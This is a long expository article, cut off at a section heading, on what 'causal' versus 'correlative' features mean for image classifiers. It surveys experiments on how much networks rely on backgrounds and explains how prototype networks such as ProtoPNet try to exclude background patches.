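# Causal and Correlative Features in Interpretable Image Classifiers, and Whether Classifiers Should Be Built to Ignore Context

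## What makes an image feature causal, correlative or contextual

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them on labeled pictures, adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The network learns to compute features, which are properties of a picture that bear on its answer, such as a curved horn or a large patch of green. Training rewards only agreement with the labels, so it doesn't specify that "cow" refers to the animal rather than the field around it.

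*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it could get the training pictures right by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. This is a thought experiment, but researchers have since measured the same effect by pasting animals onto new backgrounds.

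A common response is that classifiers should use the features that cause the label and ignore those that merely accompany it. Some researchers go further and build classifiers with readable workings, partly so that a person can check this. The phrase "causal, not correlative" covers at least four distinctions, and each divides the features of a cow photograph differently. The distinctions are where a feature lies in the picture, whether it affects the correct label or only the network's output, whether it is a cause or an effect of the thing the label names, and whether its link to the label holds from one place to another.

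### Some vocabulary

A distribution here is the relative frequency of each combination of picture type and label. The pictures used for training come from the training distribution, and those used afterwards to measure accuracy come from the test distribution. The two distributions are usually the same, because researchers shuffle one collection of pictures and set part of it aside for testing.

An environment is a setting with its own distribution of images, such as a place, a camera or a hospital. *WildIng* (2026), a work on recognising animals across regions, uses one collection of wildlife camera images from the African savanna and another from the American Southwest, where the backgrounds are semi-arid desert and pinyon-juniper woodland. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling such collections together loses information. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show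 pasture, and 90% of those from another do. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is loose, and pooling the pictures discards that evidence.

One way to find out which features a classifier uses is to make it interpretable by design, so that it computes its answer from parts a person can inspect. Prototype networks are the main example for images. They compare patches of a new picture with learned prototypes, which the user sees as patches of training pictures, and add up the similarities. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) claims that a person can interpret its model's classifications directly because each prototype encodes a part of an image. But *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that, although most prototypes matched somewhat similar patches in test pictures,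 a prototype viewed alone was often hard to identify.

Post-hoc methods explain a finished network by probing it from outside. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on inputs similar to one image, and SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among parts of the input. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, ran both on a bird classifier. The methods highlighted the bird's body but did not show whether wing shape, wing pattern or the bird's size had affected the prediction.

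Someone designing an interpretable model can decide which parts enter the computation and try to exclude background such as grass, while someone explaining a finished network can only discover that the network used it.

### Object and context

The simplest of the four distinctions is spatial. An object feature lies on the thing the label names, and a context feature lies outside it. For the label "cow", horns are an object feature and grass is a context feature. If the label were "pasture", grass would be an object feature.

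So the division depends on the list of labels, sometimes in odd ways. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of images sorted into 1,000 classes. The photograph shows a person posing with a catch and is labeled "tench", a freshwater fish. ImageNet has classes for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but none for "angler" or "person", so the person in the photograph counts as background.

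We also cannot tell from a feature's location how useful it is. A yellow ear tag is on the cow, but a classifier that depended on it would miss every cow in a country where farmers do not use such tags.

### The correct label and the model's output

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) defines a factor as spurious if intervening on it would not change the correct label, regardless of its location in the image. If we cut out the cow on grass and paste it onto a beach, the correct label is still "cow", so the grass was not causal for that label. If we instead keep the grass, erase the cow and fill the hole with more grass, "cow" is no longer correct, so the region that held the animal was causal.

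In this part of the literature, "causal feature" usually means "feature inside the region a person marked", which is a looser standard than the test. Chang and colleagues take their "causal" region from human annotations, using an exact outline of the object in some experiments and a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object, in others. A rectangle around a cow includes the grass between its legs. Even an exact outline includes the ear tag, though people would still recognize the cow without it.

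The test concerns a feature's effect on the correct label, which can differ from its effect on the classifier's output. If the background behind a cow changes from grass to a beach, a badly trained network may change its answer from "cow" to "camel", even though the correct label is still "cow". Conversely, horns can help make "cow" the correct label even if the network doesn't use them.

Sani and colleagues represent this as a causal chain in which the true label gives rise to visible features, the features give rise to pixels, and the network turns pixels into an output. A feature causes the output only if it affects pixels that the network uses. A feature that does not affect those pixels can still correlate with the output if something else causes both.

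They showed this with artificial images of bars, circles and triangles, and a classifier whose output depended only on the horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles appeared more often in images with a horizontal bar, so they also correlated with the output. They then left the horizontal bar off the list of candidate features, as an analyst who had not thought of it would, and ran a causal-discovery algorithm, which infers possible causal links from patterns of statistical independence. The algorithm still identified the vertical bar as a possible cause of the output and the triangle as only correlated with it. Ranking features by correlation would have selected the triangle too.

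The claim "this classifier uses causal features" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the features cause the classifier's output or that they make the label correct. In the cow classifier that fails on beaches, grass causes the output but doesn't make the label correct. Explanation methods, whether built-in or post-hoc, address the first meaning.

### Causes and effects

Researchers in causal inference use the words more strictly, and for images their usage is almost the opposite of the loose one. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call a prediction causal when it infers an effect from its cause, and anticausal when it infers a cause from its effect. Their example of anticausal prediction is handwriting recognition. When a person writes a 7, the intention to write that digit guides the hand and so causes the image. The label is the intended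 digit, so the classifier infers a cause from its effect.

The direction matters because of an assumption they make about mechanisms: the way a cause produces its effect does not change just because the cause becomes more or less common. Write X for the image and Y for the label. If Y causes X, then P(X|Y), the probability of an image given its label, stays fixed when the class frequencies P(Y) change. The classifier needs the opposite quantity,

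P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X),

and that one does move. Some invented numbers make the point. Say a horned brown outline appears in 80% of pictures with a cow and 20% of pictures without one. Where half of all pictures contain cows, the outline indicates a cow with probability 0.8. Where one picture in ten does, the same outline indicates a cow with probability of only about 0.31. The background played no part in this. An object feature can be perfectly well-behaved as an effect of the cow and still mean something different in a new place.

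*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) applies the strict causal vocabulary to objects in a scene. It considers interventions on the world rather than on the picture. For example, removing a car from a bridge would leave the bridge in place, but without the bridge the car could not be where it is. Over many images, objects of one kind cause the presence of another kind if removing the first would make the second disappear sufficiently more often than the other way round. A causal feature causes the presence of the labelled object, and an anticausal feature is caused by the object's presence. For a car, asphalt is causal and wheels are anticausal. The car's shadow is also anticausal, although it lies outside the car.

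In the cow example, the pasture is part of the reason the cow is standing there, while the horns are there because the cow is. In this vocabulary, the grass is closer to being a causal feature and the horns are anticausal, so a designer who asks for "causal features" but wants the classifier to rely on horns is asking for the wrong thing. Arjovsky and colleagues, who want to connect causation with learning, concede that it is "awkward" to assume a meaningful causal graph over pixels.

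Lopez-Paz and colleagues looked indirectly for signs of this pattern in real photographs. They first trained a small network to tell cause from effect, using artificial scatterplots of two variables whose causal direction they knew. Cause and effect can look different in such plots. With a straight-line relation and evenly spread noise, for example, the scatter around the line is independent of the cause but not of the effect. On a benchmark of one hundred real cause-and-effect pairs, the network got the direction right 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the previous best method.

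The researchers then used 99,309 photographs from the MSCOCO collection, covering twenty object categories: people, six kinds of animal such as cows, seven kinds of vehicle, and six household items such as chairs and bottles. A network trained on other pictures computed 512 feature scores for each photograph, and a second network computed a score for each category. For each feature and category pair, the direction-finder estimated whether the feature was a cause or an effect of the category. Separately, the researchers blacked out either the object or everything around it and measured how much each feature score changed.

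In all twenty categories, the 1% of features that looked most anticausal changed more when the object was erased than the 1% that looked most causal. With the top 20% of each, this held in sixteen categories. Features that changed when the surroundings were erased were not consistently causal or anticausal. The result for objects also disappeared when an ordinary correlation coefficient replaced the method for inferring causal direction.

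This evidence is suggestive, but much less certain than the paper implies. The paper puts the probability of a chance result at about one in a million by treating the twenty categories as independent coin tosses, yet all twenty share one pool of photographs and the same 512 features. Nobody checked the individual results, because no list exists of which features truly cause cows to be present. The method for inferring causal direction is also wrong on about a fifth of real pairs. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also note that blacking out pixels does not intervene on the scene itself. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that features on the object tend to look like effects of it, while contextual features can be either causes or effects, as the asphalt and shadow examples suggest.

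### Where the label comes from

So far "the label" has meant the presence of a cow. In a dataset, the label is a record that somebody or something made, and the direction of the causal arrow between image and label depends on how they made it. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a simple check for this direction. The image causes the annotation if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation.

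Their example is photographs of skin lesions. When the label is a laboratory's biopsy result, editing the photograph cannot change it. The disease causes the lesion's appearance, so prediction is anticausal. When someone judges the lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by eye, editing the photograph could well change the label, so prediction is causal. The pictures may be identical either way. In discussing outlines of brain tumours, they add that a model trained on hand-made annotations learns to replicate the annotation process rather than the true anatomy.

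Many cases are less clear-cut. Labels extracted from radiology reports may not be effects of the scan alone, because, as Castro and colleagues observe, the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests. *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?* (2025) treats many diagnostic labels as almost wholly determined by the report, and contrasts them with outcomes such as death within thirty days, which depend largely on the course of the disease and on external factors. Researchers disagree even about handwritten digits. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three positions: that the label causes the image, that the image causes the label, and that hidden variables cause both.

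The label "cow" could come from an annotator looking at the photograph or from a farm register recording which animal was in front of the camera. Retouching the photograph can't change the register, but the annotator's label is an effect of the picture, so anything in the picture that would sway the annotator is a cause of that label. If the animal is a brown blur in the distance, those causes may include the field.

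The intervention test also depends on how this is settled. Painting the lesion out of a photograph doesn't change the biopsy result, so if the test is read strictly, even the lesion is not causal. The test gives sensible answers only if "the label" means what a competent viewer would call the edited picture, or if the edit represents a change in the world, such as a real cow walking onto a beach. Unless otherwise noted, the following sections use "causal" in the loose sense, for a feature that makes the label correct in a competent viewer's judgment.

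### Stable and unstable

The remaining distinction is based on stability rather than causes. A feature is stable if its statistical relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. Arjovsky and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as one that we do not expect to hold in the future as it held in the past. The correlation between grass and cows is spurious in this sense because it is strong in dairy country and absent at the seaside.

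A correlation can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and night-time brightness therefore correlate, although neither causes the other. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, but it is dependable enough that a person with only a light meter could predict the tides fairly well.

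Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and sorted the reasons given for calling a feature spurious. In 126 papers (44%), the reason was that the correlation would not generalise to unseen data. In 104 (36%) it was that the feature was irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that relying on it could do harm, and in 53 (18%) that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. A paper could count under several headings, and Bell and Wang had to interpret prose that was sometimes vague. The sample also covers work on spurious correlations in general, not just interpretable image classifiers. Still, researchers in this field discuss causes so much that the 4% figure suggests they often use "causal" to mean something else, most often generalisation.

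This shift in meaning can occur within a single definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from the statistical idea of correlation without causation, then gives a formal definition in which the spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label. But grass predicts cows very well in the training pictures. It can be non-predictive only in a different environment, so the definition implicitly assumes that the environment changes.

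The table applies the four distinctions to some features of one photograph, which shows a tagged cow on grass in sunshine. It gives each feature's effect on the correct label but not on a classifier's output, which can be determined only by experimenting on the classifier.

| Feature | Where it lies | Relation to the cow's presence | Would erasing it make "cow" wrong? | Same link to "cow" elsewhere? |
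|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and horns | Object | Effect | Yes | Mostly, though it shifts with how common cows are |
| Ear tag | Object | Effect | No | Depends on local farming |
| Grass | Context | Partly a cause | No | No, it fails on the beach |
| Shadow | Context | Effect | No | Depends on the weather |

### Three meanings of "generalise"

If generalisation is what most people are after, it matters which kind. The word has at least three uses.

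The weakest form of generalization is success on new pictures from the training distribution, called in-distribution accuracy. For example, a classifier trained on cows in pastures is tested on more pictures of cows in pastures. Grass helps it recognize these cows, so removing the grass can lower its accuracy.

The cow on the beach illustrates the use of a classifier for the same task in a new environment, where success is called out-of-distribution accuracy. Castro and colleagues describe a medical example in which a model developed on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients is used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different mix of ages. The claim that object features generalise and backgrounds do not is nearly always about out-of-distribution accuracy, and it is incomplete until someone specifies the environments. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. A "natural"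 shift might mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation can hold across one shift but not the other. They add that if every conceivable distribution counted, every correlation would be spurious, because each would fail in at least one distribution.

The third use is transfer to a different classification task, such as reusing the features of a cow-and-camel classifier to tell one breed of cattle from another, or pasture from beach. A feature that is right for "cow" isn't necessarily useful for the new task. Horns are useless for telling pasture from beach, which depends mostly on the grass that the designer worked to exclude.

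## How much image classifiers rely on backgrounds

Researchers have measured how much networks rely on backgrounds by testing them on photographs from new places, pasting objects onto other backgrounds, erasing either the object or its surroundings, and sorting natural photographs by how common the setting is. Nearly every experiment has found that networks use backgrounds and lose accuracy when the backgrounds change. The size of the loss depends heavily on the method, and part of it often comes from something other than the background.

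### Animals at new camera locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

The main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera records nearly the same background every time, so a network can learn which animals go with which view. The dataset had 57,868 pictures from twenty locations in the American Southwest, covering fifteen classes of animal. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at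 the new ones. All the locations were in one region and the two test sets had similar mixes of species, so unfamiliar animals probably don't explain the difference.

A new location can change the lighting, the type of camera and the angle of view as well as the background. To see how much the surroundings mattered, Beery and colleagues trained another network on pictures cropped to a box around the animal. Its error rate was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping therefore cut the gap between the two rates from about 22 percentage points to about 11. The remaining gap must come from how the animals look in a new place, or from the strips of background left inside the box.

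Extra training pictures from the same ten locations hardly improved accuracy on cropped pictures from new locations, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) blamed poor performance in entirely different regions on both changed backgrounds and species that the network had never seen.

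### Objects on other backgrounds

Moving objects between pictures isolates the background better. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. In some versions of each picture, they hid the object and kept the background. In others, they pasted the object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class.

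Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy came from the patch that hid the object, because the patch's size gives a clue to what the object was. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

A ResNet-50, a widely used network design, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly after training on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% with the objects pasted onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and to 76.3% with them pasted onto random backgrounds. The first drop, of about 14 points, comes from the cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and mismatched scenes. The further drop of 6 points comes from losing the background's information about the class, and Xiao and colleagues use this drop as their measure of reliance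 on backgrounds. It ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine broad classes alone.

For 87.5% of objects, a search for the worst possible background found at least one that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is evidence that harmful backgrounds exist for most objects, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier would be given one.

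According to the paper's abstract, more accurate models "tend to depend on backgrounds less". A less-quoted finding in the body complicates this, because more accurate networks were also better at exploiting backgrounds, even though they were more robust when backgrounds changed. Of five networks trained on ImageNet, the least accurate (67.9% on ImageNet) scored 15.7% on background-only pictures and lost 13.6 points when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones. The most accurate (80.0%) scored 20.6% on background-only pictures and lost only 7.8 points. The trend wasn't smooth, since one of the networks in between scored only 11.9% on background-only pictures.

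Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same two trends across 32 networks. They covered the object with a white patch and had each network choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Accuracy rose from 0.89% for a small network to 5.88% for the most accurate one they list. More accurate networks also lost less accuracy when the background was replaced with plain white or a texture. Some of the correct answers with the object covered are spurious because ImageNet's boxes don't always cover every instance of an object, so a picture of ants may still show an ant. Sehwag and colleagues therefore put more weight on the comparison between networks than on the absolute numbers.

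The two trends are compatible because the tests measure different things. Hiding the object measures how much a network can infer from the background alone, while swapping the background measures how much the background influences the network when the object is visible. A better network can extract more information from both and still classify by the object when they conflict. In a related test, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used pictures that show something often found with a class, but no object of that class, and checked whether a network gave them lower scores for the class than it gave real examples. More accurate ImageNet networks tended to do better.

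If a classifier is meant to ignore backgrounds so that it stays accurate in new settings, it has to pass the swap test. A network could pass that test and still be very good at guessing "cow" from a photo of an empty field.

### How far the background is from the object

The experiments above compare matching backgrounds with mismatched ones. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the effect of backgrounds between these extremes on 35 networks of several designs. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures along accurate outlines and filled the holes by inpainting, which uses software to generate plausible scenery. A person checked each result and kept 1,137 backgrounds with no object left in them.

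They first tested the objects and backgrounds separately. Placing an object on black, white or random noise lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photograph, and the choice among these neutral backgrounds made little difference. Given the backgrounds alone, six representative networks identified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, again with 1,000 labels to choose from. Across all 35 networks, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance.

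Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave 953,862 pictures. To order these by mismatch they needed a distance between classes, and they took it from the classifiers. The last layer of such a network holds a list of weights for each class, and two classes with similar lists respond to similar features. If u and v are the lists for two classes, the distance is

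D(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is zero when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure a hen is close to other birds and a holster is close to weapons.

Average accuracy fell steadily as the pasted object's class grew more distant from the background's class. The networks each lost 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest pairings, and the mean loss was 14.5 points. The mean loss was still 9.9 points after the researchers adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cutout.

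Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew only on average across backgrounds. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, it rose instead. These backgrounds were more often human settings such as rooms and roads, while the strongest interference came mostly from natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create firmer expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this.

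The result also depends on how distance is measured. When it was measured by steps in WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings, or by the visual resemblance between example photographs, accuracy fell and then rose again as distance increased. Distances based on other networks' classification layers reproduced the steady fall, even when those networks had learned their features without labels. So the distance that predicts failure is distance in the features classifiers use to tell classes apart, which isn't quite what people usually mean when they call two things unrelated.

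The researchers also looked inside vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information from them. In some failures, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong, though the correct class was nearly always among the top five. In a larger share of failures, few patches indicated the correct object, and these failures accounted for most of the drop with distance. An unfamiliar background can therefore interfere with recognising the object as well as outweigh it in the final answer.

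### Five standard test sets

Work on avoiding backgrounds relies on a small number of test sets, and their construction affects what a good score means.

The Waterbirds dataset has two labels, "waterbird" and "landbird". Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, compared with half in the test pictures. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. The worst group is often waterbirds on land, which are rare in training.

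TravelingBirds uses the same bird photographs but keeps all 200 species as separate labels. In the training images, each species always appears in one randomly chosen type of scene. The scenes are reassigned for testing, so each species appears in a different type. A classifier that learned to identify species by scene will misclassify nearly every test image.

Spawrious contains pictures, generated by a text-to-image model, of four dog breeds in settings such as snow, jungle and beach. The dataset pairs breeds with settings in the training pictures and changes the pairings in the test pictures. In the harder versions, groups of breeds share groups of settings, so no single background identifies a breed.

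CounterAnimal contains unedited photographs that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They removed unclear pictures and labelled each remaining background by hand as snow, grass, water and so on. They then ran one network on the pictures and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, pictures with the background on which the network did best form the common or "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst form the rare or "hard" group. There are 7,174 easy pictures and 5,926 hard ones.

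Hard ImageNet also uses natural photographs, drawn from 15 ImageNet classes whose objects tend to be small or partly hidden and to appear with strong cues, such as snow around skis. It includes outlines of the objects, so researchers can erase an object and test whether a classifier still predicts its class.

| Test set | Pictures | Class and background in training | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
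| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto scenes | 95% matched | Equal numbers on water and land |
| TravelingBirds | Birds pasted onto scenes | Always matched | Each species gets a new type of scene |
| Spawrious | Generated dogs and settings | Chosen pairings | Different pairings |
| CounterAnimal | Natural photographs | None, as it is only a test set | Common or rare background |
| Hard ImageNet | Natural photographs | Whatever links ImageNet has | Object visible or erased |

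The pairings in Waterbirds, TravelingBirds and Spawrious are artificial, so researchers know exactly how strongly the background goes with the label. But they also chose the strength of that link and how badly it breaks, so a classifier's score on TravelingBirds doesn't measure how often real birds turn up somewhere unexpected. Pasted birds can also have odd edges, lighting or proportions, and the ResNet-50 figures above suggest how much such flaws can hurt performance. Because the link between background and label fails in these tests by design, using context can lower a classifier's score but can hardly ever raise it.

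Newer test sets have the same limits. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) puts 33 classes, including dishwashers and submarines, on each of a fixed list of backgrounds such as snow, forest and desert. This separates object from setting cleanly, but classifiers will rarely need to handle some of the combinations, such as a dishwasher in a forest.

Natural photographs avoid the artificial pairings but give less control, because animals on rare backgrounds may differ from other animals in ways besides the background. For example, a vulture against the sky usually has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and may be half hidden by a branch. If a classifier does worse on the vulture in the tree, the cause could be the pose or the branch in front of the bird rather than the background.

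Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this on CounterAnimal by replacing the whole background with grey. This should have closed the gap between the common and rare groups if backgrounds caused all of it, but for one large network the gap only shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They used the correct label to help pick out the animal in each picture, but a method that didn't use the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from something other than the visible background, most likely from harder pictures of the animals. The split is approximate because the animal's outline may still carry information about its surroundings.

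### Models trained on pictures and text

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from pictures labeled from a fixed list. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, instead learns to match web pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with sentences such as "A photo of a vulture" and picks the closest match. Such models did well on older robustness tests, which gave reason to hope that they relied less on backgrounds.

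Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to test how much CLIP models rely on backgrounds. The CLIP model they used to select the pictures recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. Across the whole dataset, it fell from 67.13% on the easier backgrounds to 36.95% on the harder ones. These figures exaggerate the problem because the researchers chose the groups by looking for this model's failures. Other CLIP models provide a fairer test, and their accuracy also fell, by between 9 and 24 percentage points.

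Larger CLIP models generally lost less accuracy than smaller ones. Filtering the training pictures carefully helped more reliably than adding more pictures. One large version lost 16.0 points when trained on two billion loosely filtered pictures and 9.4 when trained on one billion better-filtered ones. Captions that mentioned the background didn't clearly help. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each class usually had its own background colour, it was no more robust than an ordinarily trained classifier, even when the captions named the colour.

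More surprisingly, networks trained only on ImageNet often lost fewer points on CounterAnimal than CLIP models of the same design. For one popular size, they lost 10.0 points, while the CLIP models lost 14.4 to 20.9. This doesn't show that they rely less on backgrounds in general, because each kind of model tends to look better on the other's failures. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that a CLIP model found hard. *From What to How* (2025), which used a test that included 50 misleading cues already known from ImageNet, found the opposite ranking, with CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

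A single figure for a model's reliance on backgrounds calls for the same caution, because reliance varies so much between classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy 89 models lost in each class when the cues that usually accompany that class were weak. The losses of any two models correlated strongly, at 0.69 on average, so models tend to struggle with the same classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) lists individual cases in which one CLIP model lost 26 to 75 points when a background cue was disturbed. These cases are not a random sample, but a modest average loss can evidently hide severe losses in a few classes.

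Wang and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about pictures by joining a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model. When the models chose from only twenty labels, accuracy was lower on hard pictures than on easy ones by 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 points for LLaVA 1.5. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current assistants. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) makes CounterAnimal harder by training a classifier on pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken, with each animal appearing on only one background.

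### Reliance and error

None of these experiments shows that a classifier is wrong to use the background. Xiao and colleagues compared a network's answers picture by picture and found few cases in which the background turned a right answer into a wrong one. In about 35% of the pictures, the network was right about the original but wrong once the object was pasted onto a random background. They say the network needs the background for these pictures. The true share is probably lower, because the pasting itself will have caused some of the failures.

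Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on images that paired objects with random backgrounds, so the background did not help identify the object. This network scored 17.3 points higher than an ordinarily trained one on objects with random backgrounds, but it scored lower on the original photographs. They point out that people also use context, and that context may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted.

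Some answers counted as errors are also reasonable descriptions of the picture. When Bersch and colleagues showed networks a coastline with the object removed, one of the answers counted as wrong was "seashore", which is an ImageNet class that a coastline fits well.

Whether relying on backgrounds lowers a classifier's overall accuracy depends on how often unusual backgrounds appear in the pictures it classifies. The polar bear figures allow a rough comparison with a hypothetical classifier that ignores backgrounds and recognises 90% of polar bears everywhere. If nine in ten pictures showed snow and the rest grass, the CLIP model would be more accurate, recognising about 95%. The hypothetical classifier would be more accurate only if snow appeared in fewer than about 71% of the pictures.

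## How prototype-based classifiers keep the background out

Many interpretable image classifiers are based on ProtoPNet, a prototype network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. They designed it to identify a bird's species from parts of the bird. But the network isn't taught which parts of a photograph belong to the bird, so some prototypes are patches of background. Later designers have tried several ways to remove these.

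### ProtoPNet step by step

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, which passes small learned filters across the picture. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture, it outputs a 7 by 7 grid. Each position in the grid holds a patch embedding, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one region of the picture. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can compute the distance between a prototype and each of the 49 patch embeddings.

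It then turns distances into similarities. If z is a patch embedding and p is a prototype, their similarity is

s(z, p) = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

where ε is a very small constant. The similarity is about 0.7 when the squared distance is 1, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This maximum measures how strongly the prototype's feature is present somewhere in the picture, wherever that happens to be.

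Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes, so every picture produces 2,000 maximum similarities. In the last step, the classifier scores each species by multiplying each similarity by a weight and adding the results. At first the weight is 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing, and both add to the woodpecker's score.

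Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its filters and prototypes to minimise

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost is low when every training picture has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is low when all patches in each picture are far from the prototypes of other species. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two costs.

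The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training pictures of the same species, so the user can look at the exact patch that each prototype encodes. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it doesn't change predictions that were correct and fairly confident beforehand. The third stage adjusts the weights of the final sum and pushes those that link a prototype to other species towards zero, so that a prediction depends less on what the picture lacks.

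On cropped bird photographs, the resulting networks were 76% to 80% accurate. None was more than 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes.

### Why some prototypes land on the background

All three terms in the first training stage depend only on class labels and distances. Suppose every gull in the training pictures stands by water and no other bird does. A water prototype for "gull" then has a close match in every gull picture, which lowers the cluster cost, and no close match in other pictures, which lowers the separation cost. It also raises the gull score in gull pictures, which reduces the classification error. A beak prototype can't do better on any of these terms, and it may do worse because a beak looks different in different poses and may be hidden, while water often fills many patches.

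The separation cost may even favour backgrounds when classes look alike. According to *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), the cluster and separation costs together push prototypes as far as possible from the boundary between classes, and these prototypes can land on the background. This is plausibly because the wings of two similar sparrow species have similar embeddings, so a prototype on either wing is penalised for being close to the other species.

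Chen and colleagues kept out some of the background by training mainly on photographs cropped to a box around the bird. They also trained three versions on whole photographs, and these were 4.4 to 5.8 percentage points less accurate than their cropped counterparts. The extra background may explain some of the loss, but the bird also covers fewer of the 49 patches in a whole photograph.

### Pruning

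Chen and colleagues noticed that a prototype usually shows background if the training patches nearest to it come from several classes. A program can therefore find and delete such prototypes automatically. *ProtoMIL* (2021), which adapts this procedure to scans of whole microscope slides, finds the k training patches nearest to each prototype and deletes the prototype if fewer than r of them come from its own class. It then retrains the final layers to compensate for the deleted prototypes.

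This rule tests whether a prototype is specific to its class, which is only loosely related to whether it lies on the object. The rule can therefore mistakenly delete prototypes of object parts that several classes share. *ProtoPShare* (2020) examined the prototypes that ProtoPNet's rule deletes and judged that around 30% showed meaningful parts of the object.

The rule can also keep a background prototype because the background separates the classes. In the gull example, all the patches nearest to the water prototype come from gull pictures, so the rule keeps it. The same would happen on Waterbirds, where most water patches come from photographs labeled "waterbird". Pruning therefore removes backgrounds that are only weakly correlated with the class and keeps those most likely to cause errors in a new environment. It makes explanations tidier, but a designer can't rely on it to make a classifier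 work both in a pasture and on a beach.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

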